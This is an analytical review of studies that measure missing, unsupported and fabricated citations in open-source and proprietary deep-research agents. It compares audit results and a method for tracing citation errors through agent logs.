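Ben Avraham and colleagues don't report what citation instructions either agent's prompts contained during the test, so it is unclear why the two agents rarely cite. They may have had no instruction to cite, or they may have failed to follow one. It is also plausible that they rarely cite because their developers optimized them for short answers. Whether either project has changed its instructions since the test is unclear.

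### Citations and accuracy

LangChain's agent had the highest citation integrity but the lowest factuality score, at 44.64, compared with 55.09 for Tongyi and 58.15 for Smolagents. It also came last on each of the three benchmarks.

To measure factuality, the program picks the 30 most important factual claims in a report and searches the web for evidence on each one. The search queries leave out the claim's figures so that the program doesn't find only pages that agree with the claim. For a claim that inflation dropped to 2 percent, it might search for "current inflation rate". As with faithfulness, partly supported claims get half credit and unverifiable claims don't count.

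Three agents are far too few to show that citing more makes a report less accurate. Report length doesn't explain the result. Smolagents wrote the longest reports (3,000 to 3,700 words on average) and Tongyi the shortest (1,400 to 1,500), yet both were more accurate than LangChain's agent (1,600 to 1,800). The same errors may have lowered both of LangChain's scores. For example, if its agent changes a figure while condensing a page, the claim becomes false and its citation no longer supports it.

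That can't be the whole explanation, because LangChain's factuality was between 38 and 49 percent on the three benchmarks, while its faithfulness was between about 6 and 11 percent. The two measures cover different sets of claims, but the difference is so large that many of LangChain's claims must have been true even though their citations didn't support them. The same researchers showed that citations can also support false claims.

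Smolagents led on two other measures of content, reasoning and coverage of key facts. It covered 76 percent of the facts that the evaluators' program expected in an answer, compared with 66 percent for LangChain's agent and 58 percent for Tongyi. The agents' scores for writing quality were within three points of each other. Someone who compared the reports without checking citations would probably prefer those from Smolagents, which cited almost no sources.

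### What three agents can and cannot show

The comparison shows that missing and unsupported citations occur separately in real agents, and that an agent can find and explain accurate information without citing its sources.

The comparison can't show whether the code or the model caused a low score, because each agent used a different model. Smolagents could have scored low because its code might lose web addresses, its prompts might not ask for citations, or Claude Opus 4.6 might leave them out. To separate these causes, researchers could run one agent's code with several models, and one model with several agents' code. The first test is clearly practical, since *HF Open Deep Research*, a page of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, lists runs of Hugging Face's agent with 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek. The leaderboard compares accuracy and cost, but the same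 design would work for citations.

Ben Avraham and colleagues conclude that poor citation is a systemic weakness of open-source agents. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't score any proprietary agents, which might do just as badly on the same measures. The scores also cover only one early-2026 version of each agent, using models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced.

### The same test with other judges

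A language model was used to determine which claims counted as cited and which sources supported them, so a different judge could have given different scores. To test this, Ben Avraham and colleagues repeated the evaluation on DeepResearch Bench with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 as judges.

| Score | Judge | LangChain | Smolagents | Tongyi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation integrity | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.43 | 2.45 | 0.00 |
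| Citation integrity | DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.24 | 6.02 | 0.00 |
| Citation integrity | Kimi K2.5 | 17.70 | 3.25 | 0.00 |
| Reputation of cited sites | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.32 | 9.44 | 0.00 |
| Reputation of cited sites | DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.14 | 60.72 | 6.22 |
| Reputation of cited sites | Kimi K2.5 | 84.63 | 13.30 | 0.00 |

All three judges ranked the agents in the same order on every measure except writing quality. Although Smolagents' backbone model and the original judge both came from Anthropic, favoritism is unlikely to explain the agent's good results, because the other two judges also ranked it first for key facts and reasoning. All three judges rated LangChain's agent the least accurate.

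The three judges' agreement is weaker evidence for the size of the scores than for the ranking. The agents' citation scores were so far apart that even an imprecise judge would rank them correctly, and all three judges can share the same mistakes. Ben Avraham and colleagues compared some of their other measures with human judgments, but not citation integrity.

Smolagents' score for the reputation of its cited sites was 9.44 with Claude as the judge and 61 with DeepSeek. The lowest rating for any site is 1 out of 10, which equals 10 on this scale, so an average below 10 is possible only if reports without citations count as zero. DeepSeek must have found cited sites in many more of Smolagents' reports than Claude did. More generous ratings can't explain the difference, because the two judges gave LangChain's sites almost the same score. If Smolagents' sites were about as reputable as LangChain's,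 Claude found some in roughly 11 percent of the reports and DeepSeek in roughly 70 percent.

The reputation scores aren't fully reliable. On ResearchRubrics, Smolagents scored zero for reputation but 2.03 for citation integrity, which requires at least one cited site. Still, the jump suggests that many of its reports mention sources in a form that DeepSeek counted as a citation but Claude did not, such as a list of links at the end. Smolagents' citation integrity was only 6 even with DeepSeek as the judge, so few claims had a source that supported them. But in many of these reports, the agent may have named its sources without connecting them to particular claims.

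## Audits of finished reports

Other research teams have found missing and unsupported citations in agents that Ben Avraham and colleagues didn't test. Their audits date from July 2025 to September 2026. Some count citations, some compare the cited pages with the text, and some only check whether the cited page or paper exists. Several cover mostly proprietary systems, which serve here only as a comparison.

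### Agents that cite nothing

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open research models: Search-R1, ASearcher, WebExplorer, WebThinker and Tongyi. Around November 2025, each answered 100 questions from ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark on scientific literature, and none cited any sources. The table compares some of these models with other systems on the benchmark's four measures, which run from 0 to 100. Answer precision is roughly how relevant the answer is, and a dash means that the system gave no citations.

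| System | Expected content covered | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | 89.5 | 96.4 | – | – |
| WebThinker, report mode | 91.2 | 95.5 | – | – |
| GPT-5 with web search | 92.3 | 93.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 91.5 | 95.6 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-8B with search snippets | 69.2 | 92.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's tools and prompt | 42.8 | 92.1 | 53.7 | 40.3 |
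| Ai2 ScholarQA | 88.1 | 89.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 |

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the four measures, and a missing citation score counts as zero. Tongyi scored 46.5 overall and GPT-5 with web search scored 74.8. Their content and relevance scores add up to almost the same total, so nearly all of the gap comes from citations. Tongyi had material to cite, because it averaged 23 tool calls per question.

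Shao and colleagues note that developers train most open research models on questions with short, checkable answers, which fits the history of Tongyi and Smolagents. The researchers ran Tongyi and WebExplorer with the original code and default settings, except that a different model summarized long pages. The zeros therefore reflect the agents' default behavior, and the agents might cite sources with a different prompt.

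The two rows for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, suggest that the setup strongly affects citation. In the first, the model received ten search snippets and a simple instruction to answer from them. The instruction didn't mention citations, and the model gave none. In the second, it used the tools and prompt that Shao and colleagues wrote for their own agent, DR Tulu. Every retrieved snippet has an ID, and the prompt instructs the model to wrap each supported claim in a tag with that ID. With no extra training, the model reached a citation precision of 54 percent and a recall of 40 percent. The tools also changed, and the answers covered much less of the expected content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the citation instruction. But it does show that even a small open-weight model can cite sources when it receives their IDs and the prompt requires citations.

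Ai2 ScholarQA, which has open code but runs on Anthropic's proprietary Claude Sonnet, had better citation scores than any of the proprietary systems. It follows a fixed sequence of steps designed for scientific literature, so it may do less well elsewhere. Still, its scores show that not all open-source agents cite badly.

A more recent audit found the same failure in systems built to automate scientific research. In *BizSage* (September 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues compared their own business research agent with six others. They extracted every citation from twenty outputs of each system.

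| System | Citations in 20 outputs | Citations per output |
|---|---|---|
| BizSage | 894 | 45 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 98 | 5 |
| EvoScientist | 75 | 4 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 0 | 0 |
| ResearchAgent | 0 | 0 |
| Idea2Story | 0 | 0 |
| AI Co-Scientist | 0 | 0 |

The last two systems write research ideas and plans rather than literature surveys, so their lack of citations is less surprising. AI-Scientist-v2 and ResearchAgent were asked to survey the literature on a topic, as BizSage was, but cited nothing. The two rivals that did cite sources gave only four or five references per survey.

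Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate surveys from 1 to 5 for "grounding", which they define as the reliability of the citations. When all the systems ran on GPT-5.5, AI-Scientist-v2 scored 3.57, second only to BizSage. EvoScientist scored 2.20 and InternAgent 1.97, although the audit found citations in their surveys and none in those by AI-Scientist-v2. The ratings cover more surveys than the audit, so some of those by AI-Scientist-v2 may have had references. Still, a judge that gives one overall rating can apparently miss a complete lack of citations, which a count would catch.

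### One agent with fourteen models

Onweller and colleagues (May 2026) kept the agent the same and changed the model, unlike Ben Avraham and colleagues. Their prompt required citations in a set format and a minimum amount of searching. The questions came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Queries with a validly cited report | Links that load | Pages on the right topic | Claims supported |
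|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Codex | 100.0 | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| Pixtral Large (open-weight) | 16.7 | 100.0 | 64.9 | 51.4 |
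| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0 | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 30.0 | 80.8 | 60.6 | 34.3 |
| OSS-120B (open-weight) | 40.0 | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

The three open-weight models produced a validly cited report for 17 to 40 percent of queries, compared with 83 to 100 percent for the proprietary models. They also searched less, making 7 to 60 tool calls compared with 73 to 211. A report with only a few valid citations could count as a success, so the success rate doesn't measure claim attribution. A failure could mean that the model cited nothing, used the wrong format or never finished the report. Three models are also too few to generalize to all open-weight models.

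The sample is probably smaller than the 130 queries that Onweller and colleagues report. Every success rate in their table is a multiple of 1/30, and several are impossible with 130 queries. For example, Pixtral Large's 16.7 percent is 5 out of 30, while the nearest possible values with 130 queries are 16.2 and 16.9 percent. If each model answered only 30 queries, all of Pixtral Large's other scores come from five reports.

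In the earlier comparison, Smolagents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and cited a source for only about 1 to 5 percent of its claims. In one row of the table here, the same model, with a different agent and a prompt that required citations, gave valid citations on 93 percent of queries. The two measures aren't equivalent, but the model clearly can cite sources. This makes it more likely that Smolagents' code or prompts caused the missing citations.

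### Working links that don't support the text

The same table shows how unsupported citations can go unnoticed. For twelve of the fourteen models, at least 94 percent of links worked, and all the proprietary models cited pages on the right topic at least 80 percent of the time. But the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from 24 to 77 percent.

GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of citing relevant pages that don't support the claim. In its reports, 100.0 percent of the links loaded and 93.7 percent led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7 percent of the claims had support. At least 46 percent of its citations therefore pointed to a relevant page that didn't back the claim. A reader who only glanced at the page's headline would not notice the error. A smaller share of OSS-120B's claims had support, but its errors were easier to spot because 16 percent of its links didn't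 load and 31 percent failed the topic check.

Onweller and colleagues argue that models cite less accurately when they cite more. GPT-5 Mini fits this pattern, with the most cited claims and the lowest support of any proprietary model. But the argument relies on comparing three companies' models, which differ in much more than how often they cite. A separate test by the same team, which varied how much one model searched, is better evidence.

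Han and colleagues included one open-source agent, WebThinker, in their results for DEER (first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026). The systems wrote reports on 50 expert-level tasks. DEER's "information integrity" score combines several measures, including the share of claims that sources support and the reliability and variety of those sources. Its "information sufficiency" score reflects how much evidence and how many references the report contains. Both scores are out of 10.

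| System | Information integrity | Information sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| WebThinker | 6.21 | 6.40 |
| OpenAI's research agent | 7.14 | 6.89 |
| Google's research agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.01 | 7.61 |
| Anthropic's research agent (Claude Opus 4.5) | 6.04 | 5.66 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 5.63 | 6.17 |
| GPT-5 without web search | 2.11 | 4.16 |

WebThinker's integrity score of 6.21 is slightly higher than those of Google's and Anthropic's agents. It almost certainly cited sources to score that high, since no model without web search scored above 2.3. Yet Shao and colleagues found no citations from WebThinker in either of its modes. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, or their programs may have recognized different citation formats. An agent that cites nothing in one test may therefore cite sources in another. The integrity score doesn't measure how many of WebThinker's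 citations were unsupported, because it combines support with the quality of the sources.

### Cited and uncited statements in the same report

Unusually, *ReportBench* checks uncited statements as well as cited ones. It collected reports from OpenAI's and Google's web interfaces in July 2025, using 100 prompts derived from published survey papers. It also gave four ordinary models a search engine and a page reader, with at most five tool calls each.

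For cited statements, GPT-4o looked for the most relevant passage on the cited page and judged whether it was consistent with the statement. For uncited statements, the program first removed those that were common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then searched the web and each judged every remaining statement three times. The majority of the six votes decided whether a statement was counted as true.

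| System | Cited statements that matched their source | Uncited statements judged true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Google's research agent | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 73.7% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 59.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 44.9% | 98.5% |
| OpenAI o3 with search | 31.4% | 82.2% |

An average report from OpenAI's agent had about 19 cited statements that didn't match their sources and fewer than two uncited statements that the judges considered false. This doesn't mean the uncited statements were more reliable, because the first count measures whether sources support the statements and the second measures whether the statements are true. Many of the 19 mismatched statements may be true. Uncited statements may also be easier to get right, for example if agents cite sources mainly for specific figures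 and leave general remarks uncited.

The contrast shows that a missing citation is weak evidence of an error. The judges confirmed more than 90% of uncited statements for every system except o3. They may have confirmed some false statements, because language models trained on similar text can make the same errors, but such shared errors would have to be very common to reverse the result.

OpenAI's research agent ran on o3, and the first column shows that 79 percent of its cited statements matched their sources, compared with 31 percent for o3 with a basic search tool. *ReportBench* suggests that OpenAI added a writing stage or trained the agent further. Either way, sharing a model doesn't guarantee similar citations. The choice of model matters too, since Claude 4 Sonnet, with the same basic tools as o3, did as well as Google's full research agent.

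### Fabricated links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) measured the share of fabricated links in reports from ten proprietary systems. Two were deep research agents and eight were models with web search. The reports, collected earlier for DeepResearch Bench, contained about 23,000 web addresses.

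The team's program tried to open each link. If it got an error, it looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A link with a saved copy counted as real but now offline, and a link without one counted as fabricated. By this test, the systems fabricated 3 to 13 percent of their links.

Google's research agent had the highest rate of probably fabricated addresses, 13.3 percent. It cited 113 addresses per report on average, so about 15 of them were probably fabricated. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent and cited 41 addresses per report, so between one and two were probably fabricated. Most of its broken links had a saved copy, which means they had once led to real pages. None of the broken links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had a saved copy, so all of them counted as fabricated. Rao and colleagues think these models may write some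 addresses without taking them from search results.

The pooled fabrication rate was 10.7 percent for research agents and 4.8 percent for models with web search. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the research agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The difference between the pooled rates is therefore mostly due to Google's agent.

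Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because their program didn't count pages that block automated visitors as broken. There is also an error in the other direction, since a real page that went offline before the Wayback Machine saved it would count as fabricated. We can't be sure which error is larger.

These rates don't cover open-source agents. DeepResearch Bench included reports from one, Nvidia's AI-Q, but Rao and colleagues excluded them because every link was classified as fabricated but had an undefined status. They took this as a sign that the agent hadn't really searched the web. But AI-Q is designed to search the web, so a fault in extracting or checking the links is at least as plausible. The 100 percent fabrication rate therefore shouldn't be treated as a result.

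The September 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues gives early evidence on systems closer to the open-source agents. They looked up each cited work in CrossRef, a register of academic publications, and had people review those without a match. Five of InternAgent-1.5's 98 citations were fabricated (5.1 percent), as were two of EvoScientist's 75 (2.7 percent). These counts are too small to rank the two systems. BizSage had none among its 894, but this is less impressive because the system takes its sources from a fixed collection of over 130,000 papers.

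The reviewers also found that about 40 percent of InternAgent's real citations came from unrelated fields. These citations would all pass a check for fabricated references, but they are unlikely to support a claim about business. The audit didn't compare individual claims with the papers cited for them, so BizSage could still have unsupported citations despite its perfect score.

Fabricated links are comparatively easy to remove. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the program but kept including addresses that the program had flagged, and 7.5 percent of its final links were still broken.

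### Why the percentages can't be ranked

OpenAI's research agent appears in four of these audits, and each gives it a different kind of score.

| Audit | Date | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ReportBench* | July 2025 | Cited statements that match their source | 79% |
| Shao and colleagues | About November 2025 | Citation precision | 77% |
| Shao and colleagues | About November 2025 | Citation recall | 43% |
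| Han and colleagues | March 2026 | Support, reliability and variety of sources combined | 7.14 out of 10 |
| Rao and colleagues | April 2026, on older reports | Cited addresses that are probably fabricated | 3.5% |

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Uncited sentences lower citation recall but not precision. Rao and colleagues count web addresses, so a page cited for ten claims counts once. *LiveResearchBench* scores missing citations by the number of errors a judge finds rather than as a share.

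Two audits that measure support can apply different rules. Onweller and colleagues use backward attribution and fail any claim that the page leaves uncertain, whereas *ReportBench* checks only statements with an explicit citation. The same report would probably score lower under Onweller's rules, so the difference between 79 percent for OpenAI's agent in 2025 and 48 percent for GPT-5.4 in 2026 does not show that OpenAI's citations became worse.

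Leaving out reports without citations can also make a system look better than it is. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, Pixtral Large scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on citation support, but it produced a cited report for only one query in six, while GPT-5.4 did so for every query.

Broken links can change the result further. Du and colleagues scored Google's agent as 81 percent accurate on DeepResearch Bench in 2025, and Rao and colleagues later found that 18.5 percent of the links in its reports for that benchmark didn't load. If the accuracy score left out broken links, and the same links were already broken when the agent was scored, only about 66 percent of its citations led to a page that supported the claim. If the score counted broken links as failures, the figure is still 81 percent.

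Finally, the audits used different questions and tested different systems. A literature survey requires academic papers, many of them behind paywalls, while a BrowseComp question requires an obscure fact that may appear on a single page. Most of the audits also tested models that their developers have since replaced. Comparisons between two systems are most informative when the same team tested both at about the same time, on the same questions and with the same judge.

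## Tracing errors through an agent's steps

An evaluator can see from a finished report that a citation is missing or wrong, but needs the log of the run to find out how that happened. An early version of *TrajectoryKit*, for instance, saves every turn, tool call and sub-agent to a file, with each sub-agent's log nested inside that of the agent that started it. With such a log, an evaluator can compare the text each agent received with the text it passed on.

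Making this comparison by hand takes a long time. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven experts annotated 2,790 logs, and each expert spent over 300 hours on the task. Searching for matching words doesn't help much, because the wording changes from step to step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes reliably tracing single claims through long runs as an open problem.

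In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published an automatic method for research agents. They applied it to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source agents on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

### Testing a single step

The method compares an agent's output with its input and assumes that the input was correct, so it attributes to the agent only the errors that the agent added. The agent should stay faithful to its input, carry over the citations, and leave out anything that had no citation.

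Suppose AI-Q's orchestrator writes that bus trips in Veldmark rose 18 percent. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, copies every passage in the orchestrator's inputs that supports the sentence, and a program checks that the copies match the inputs word for word. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. Otherwise, the method removes the passages without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.

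The judge then looks for citations that cover the sentence, either in it or nearby. If there are none, the error is an uncited output. Otherwise, the method keeps only the passages from the cited sources. If these don't support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. A sentence that passes every test counts as correct.

| Error type | Example from an AI-Q report | Failure in the finished report |
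|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A sentence about a Japanese study of food safety makes two points that appear nowhere in the orchestrator's inputs | Either one |
| Reliance on uncited input | A sentence about interpreting investment models repeats a point from a note that gave no source for it | Either one |
| Uncited output | A note cites Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator's paraphrase of the note has no citation | Missing citation |
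| Insufficient citations | Figures on central banks' reserves come from one World Bank document, but the sentence cites another | Unsupported citation |

Only two labels, uncited output and insufficient citations, each correspond exactly to one of the two failures. The method gives each sentence one label and stops at the first error, so a hallucinated sentence without a citation counts only as a hallucination. The number of uncited outputs therefore understates how many sentences lack a citation.

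"Hallucination" here also means only that a claim was missing from what the agent received, so the claim can be true and its citation may even partly support it. In the food-safety example, the cited page discusses some of the points that were missing from the orchestrator's inputs. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model already knew about them.

### Following a sentence back to its origin

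The method first finds the sentences in a finished report that need a citation but have none that supports them. It checks these sentences against the logged copies of web pages, so dead links and paywalls don't affect the result. It then tests the orchestrator's step. If the orchestrator passes, the method tests the agent that wrote the supporting passages, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

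One AI-Q report states that the US Space Force plans to put its data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The sentence cites three real articles, but none of them mentions this plan. The orchestrator passes the test because a sub-agent's note makes the same claim and cites articles for it. The sub-agent also passes because it took the claim from an answer written by Tavily, a commercial search service. None of the pages that Tavily summarized contains the claim, so the method labels Tavily's answer a hallucination.

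This example shows how the recursion works, but it is not typical. The method traced 200 of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator, 35 to the note-writing sub-agents and apparently just this one to the search service.

Two other errors began with sub-agents. In one, the sub-agent invented commands for Google's cloud software and cited the official manual. The orchestrator kept the citation but reduced the commands to a vague recommendation, which made the invention harder to notice. In the other, the sub-agent wrote a note with figures for pension funds' investments in infrastructure and cited an OECD report that doesn't support them. The figures came from other documents that the sub-agent had read but not cited. The orchestrator copied the figures and the wrong citation.

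The method is biased toward blaming the orchestrator because it tests the orchestrator first and stops if it finds an error, even if a sub-agent also made one. For example, if a sub-agent invents a figure and the orchestrator repeats it without the citation, the method records an uncited output by the orchestrator and never checks the sub-agent, so it misses the invented figure.

### How often the method is right

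To check the labels, graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. Two students judged each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The method's label matched the students' for 38 of the 50 sentences (76 percent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the method and the students. It was 0.71 between the first two students, so people also found some of these sentences hard to classify. The method and the students also chose the same supporting passages for 75 percent of the relevant sentences.

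With only 50 sentences checked, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 63 to 86 percent. Hirsch and colleagues argue that checking the labels and the supporting passages validates the whole tracing procedure, since the recursion uses nothing else. But errors can add up over several steps. If each label had an independent 76 percent chance of being right, two consecutive labels would both be right only 58 percent of the time. This matters less for AI-Q, where most traces end at the first step. The students didn't check any sentences from MS-Agent or TrajectoryKit, whose notes require different rules for matching text to sources.

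Other attempts to trace errors automatically have been less accurate. In one setting in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), automated tracing identified the right agent in 52 to 69 percent of cases and the right step in 23 to 38 percent. The best automated auditor tested by Wang and colleagues found the first error in 24 percent of logs. Those auditors had to search a long log for an error, whereas Hirsch and colleagues' method starts from a sentence already known to be badly cited.

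### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues ran each agent on 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit. These differences are too large for moderate sampling error to erase, but the exact values are less certain. For example, AI-Q's recall was 64.5 percent on all 50 English questions. The scores also exclude tables, which often contain a report's numbers.

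For the error rates in the next table, the team sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, whether or not the text reached the final report. The last column covers only errors in the final report and shows which agent the method traced them to.

| System | Agent or step | Model | Sentences with an error | Hallucinations among these errors | Share of final report's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
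| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 31% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Note-writing sub-agents | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 79% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Search service's answers | Tavily | 62.0% | Not stated | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 0% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 78% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Note-writing sub-agents | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 92% | 0% |
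| MS-Agent | Summaries of single pages | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | Not stated | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | Most | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Note-writing sub-agents | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | Most | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of single pages | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | Most | 0% |

AI-Q's orchestrator makes errors less than half as often as its sub-agents, yet it accounts for 85 percent of the errors in the reports. One reason is that it writes every sentence the reader sees, while many of the sub-agents' errors never reach the report. The order of the search probably also increases the orchestrator's share.

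Even in AI-Q, the best of the three systems, the orchestrator's most common error was omitting a citation when the notes had given the right source. These uncited outputs made up about 48 percent of its errors, and hallucinations made up another 30 percent.

At MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99 percent of the errors concerned citations. Some of MS-Agent's finished reports cited internal notes by their codes instead of web addresses. The method ignores these codes, so a sentence can count as uncited even if the note supports it. This is probably the easiest error to fix, since an ordinary program could replace each code with the note's web addresses. Hirsch and colleagues don't report how many errors came from these codes.

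Hallucinations made up about 11 percent of all errors in MS-Agent's reports. The orchestrator contributed almost none of them, so hallucinations must have been roughly a fifth of the errors traced to the reporter. But in the sample of the reporter's own sentences, 78 percent of the errors were hallucinations. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the orchestrator may have edited out many of the reporter's hallucinations.

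In TrajectoryKit's reports, 95 percent of the errors were hallucinations. The orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a real source that doesn't contain it. The result is an unsupported citation that looks well researched because the number is exact. The reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of report quality.

### Other evidence from logs

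In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also separated invented claims from claims with the wrong source. They tested five proprietary agents and one open-source agent, from Salesforce. If the cited pages didn't support a claim, their program searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as misattributed if another page supported it, and as fabricated if none did.

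Salesforce's open-source agent misattributed 21.4 percent of its claims, compared with 7.5 to 12.6 percent for the proprietary agents. It fabricated 10.6 percent, close to the test's lowest rate of 9.8 percent. So most of its badly grounded claims had support somewhere in the material it had read, but it cited the wrong page, as happened with the World Bank figures in AI-Q's report.

The comparison with the proprietary agents is weaker evidence. The percentages are shares of all claims, and only a claim with a citation can be misattributed, so an agent that cites more has more chances to misattribute a claim. The 100 questions were also a stress test. The team kept the ones where two other open-source agents hallucinated most, and added 25 that have no answer.

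The two studies of logs also differ on when errors begin. Zhan and colleagues divided each run into thirds. In Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to other errors came in the first third. In Salesforce's agent, over 40 percent of errors came in the last third. These late errors fit Hirsch and colleagues' finding that most problems start with the orchestrator, although an even spread would put a third of errors in the last third anyway. The early errors in the other two agents suggest that checking only the final writing step could miss where a problem began.

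Searching seems to cause few errors. Experts working with Wang and colleagues marked errors in 2.9 percent of the retrieval steps, 60.5 percent of the steps where an agent chose between candidate answers, and 51.8 percent of the steps where it wrote its final answer. Part of this difference arises because the experts counted a failed search or a tentative idea as an error only if the agent later relied on it. The agents also answered short questions instead of writing cited reports.

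### Do weaker models cause different errors?

Hirsch and colleagues think a model's capability largely determines the type of error it makes. The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent run on strong models and mostly make citation errors, while the weaker models beneath them mostly hallucinate. TrajectoryKit uses one small model throughout and hallucinates at every stage. They call this evidence observational and note that a proper test would run the same system with the same model in every role.

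The best support comes from the two systems that summarize single pages. GPT-5 nano made errors in 0.9 percent of the sentences in MS-Agent's summaries, while gpt-oss-20b made errors in 14.9 percent of the sentences in TrajectoryKit's. Hirsch and colleagues call the two tasks "otherwise identical", but MS-Agent cuts pages off at 50,000 characters and TrajectoryKit at 200,000, so longer pages could explain some of the difference.

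The results within MS-Agent don't fit the explanation as well. GPT-5 nano, its weakest model, made the fewest errors, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made errors in 47 to 62 percent of sentences. The task mattered more than the model here, since GPT-5 nano had the easier job of summarizing one page at a time and GPT-5 mini had to combine material from several sources.

The systems also differ in ways that could affect the type of error:

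- MS-Agent's orchestrator edits a draft that the reporter has already written. It can't add a hallucination to a sentence that it leaves alone, which may explain its rate of zero better than the strength of GPT-5 does.
- AI-Q's orchestrator receives notes with citation markers and can request a list of all the sources found. TrajectoryKit's notes have no markers, and it has no such list, so its orchestrator has to work out which source belongs to which claim. A stronger model might also struggle with this, although it doesn't explain the invented statistics.
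- Because TrajectoryKit's notes have no markers, the method credits each sentence in them with every page the sub-agent found. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that this makes citation errors less likely to show up. It can't have created the hallucinations, which the method tests for first.

Capability also doesn't predict whether citations will be missing or unsupported. In the comparison by Ben Avraham and colleagues, LangChain's agent, which ran on GPT-5, gave many unsupported citations, while Tongyi's much smaller model gave almost none at all.

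A few experiments change one factor at a time. In one, Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and reran 20 questions. The agent's behavior barely changed. For example, the share of late errors that spread from earlier ones went from 43.4 to 42.7 percent, and the agent still favored information that its sources repeated. This suggests that some weaknesses come from an agent's design, but the team didn't measure whether the mix of citation errors changed.

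Wang and colleagues ran two agent frameworks with three models each, and both the framework and the model affected which type of error came first. Runs with GPT-5 most often went wrong because the agent relied on weak evidence, while runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro most often went wrong because the agent mishandled a condition in the question. All the models were among the strongest available, so these differences have little to do with capability.

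Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, tested whether models notice that several web pages repeat the same weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Seven of the twelve models presented such claims as established in 29 to 96 percent of cases, and the other five in 0 to 5 percent. The results also depended on what one step passed to the next. GPT-4o recognized the weak source in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. When the summary included GPT-4o's verdict, only 3 did.

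That experiment was about source reliability rather than citation accuracy, but a summary can lose a citation in the same way. Hirsch and colleagues also raised AI-Q's citation recall by about five points without changing its models, by altering either the orchestrator's instructions or the notes it received. Model capability probably affects how often an agent invents claims, but the design of the handoffs determines whether a correct source is still attached when the orchestrator starts to write.

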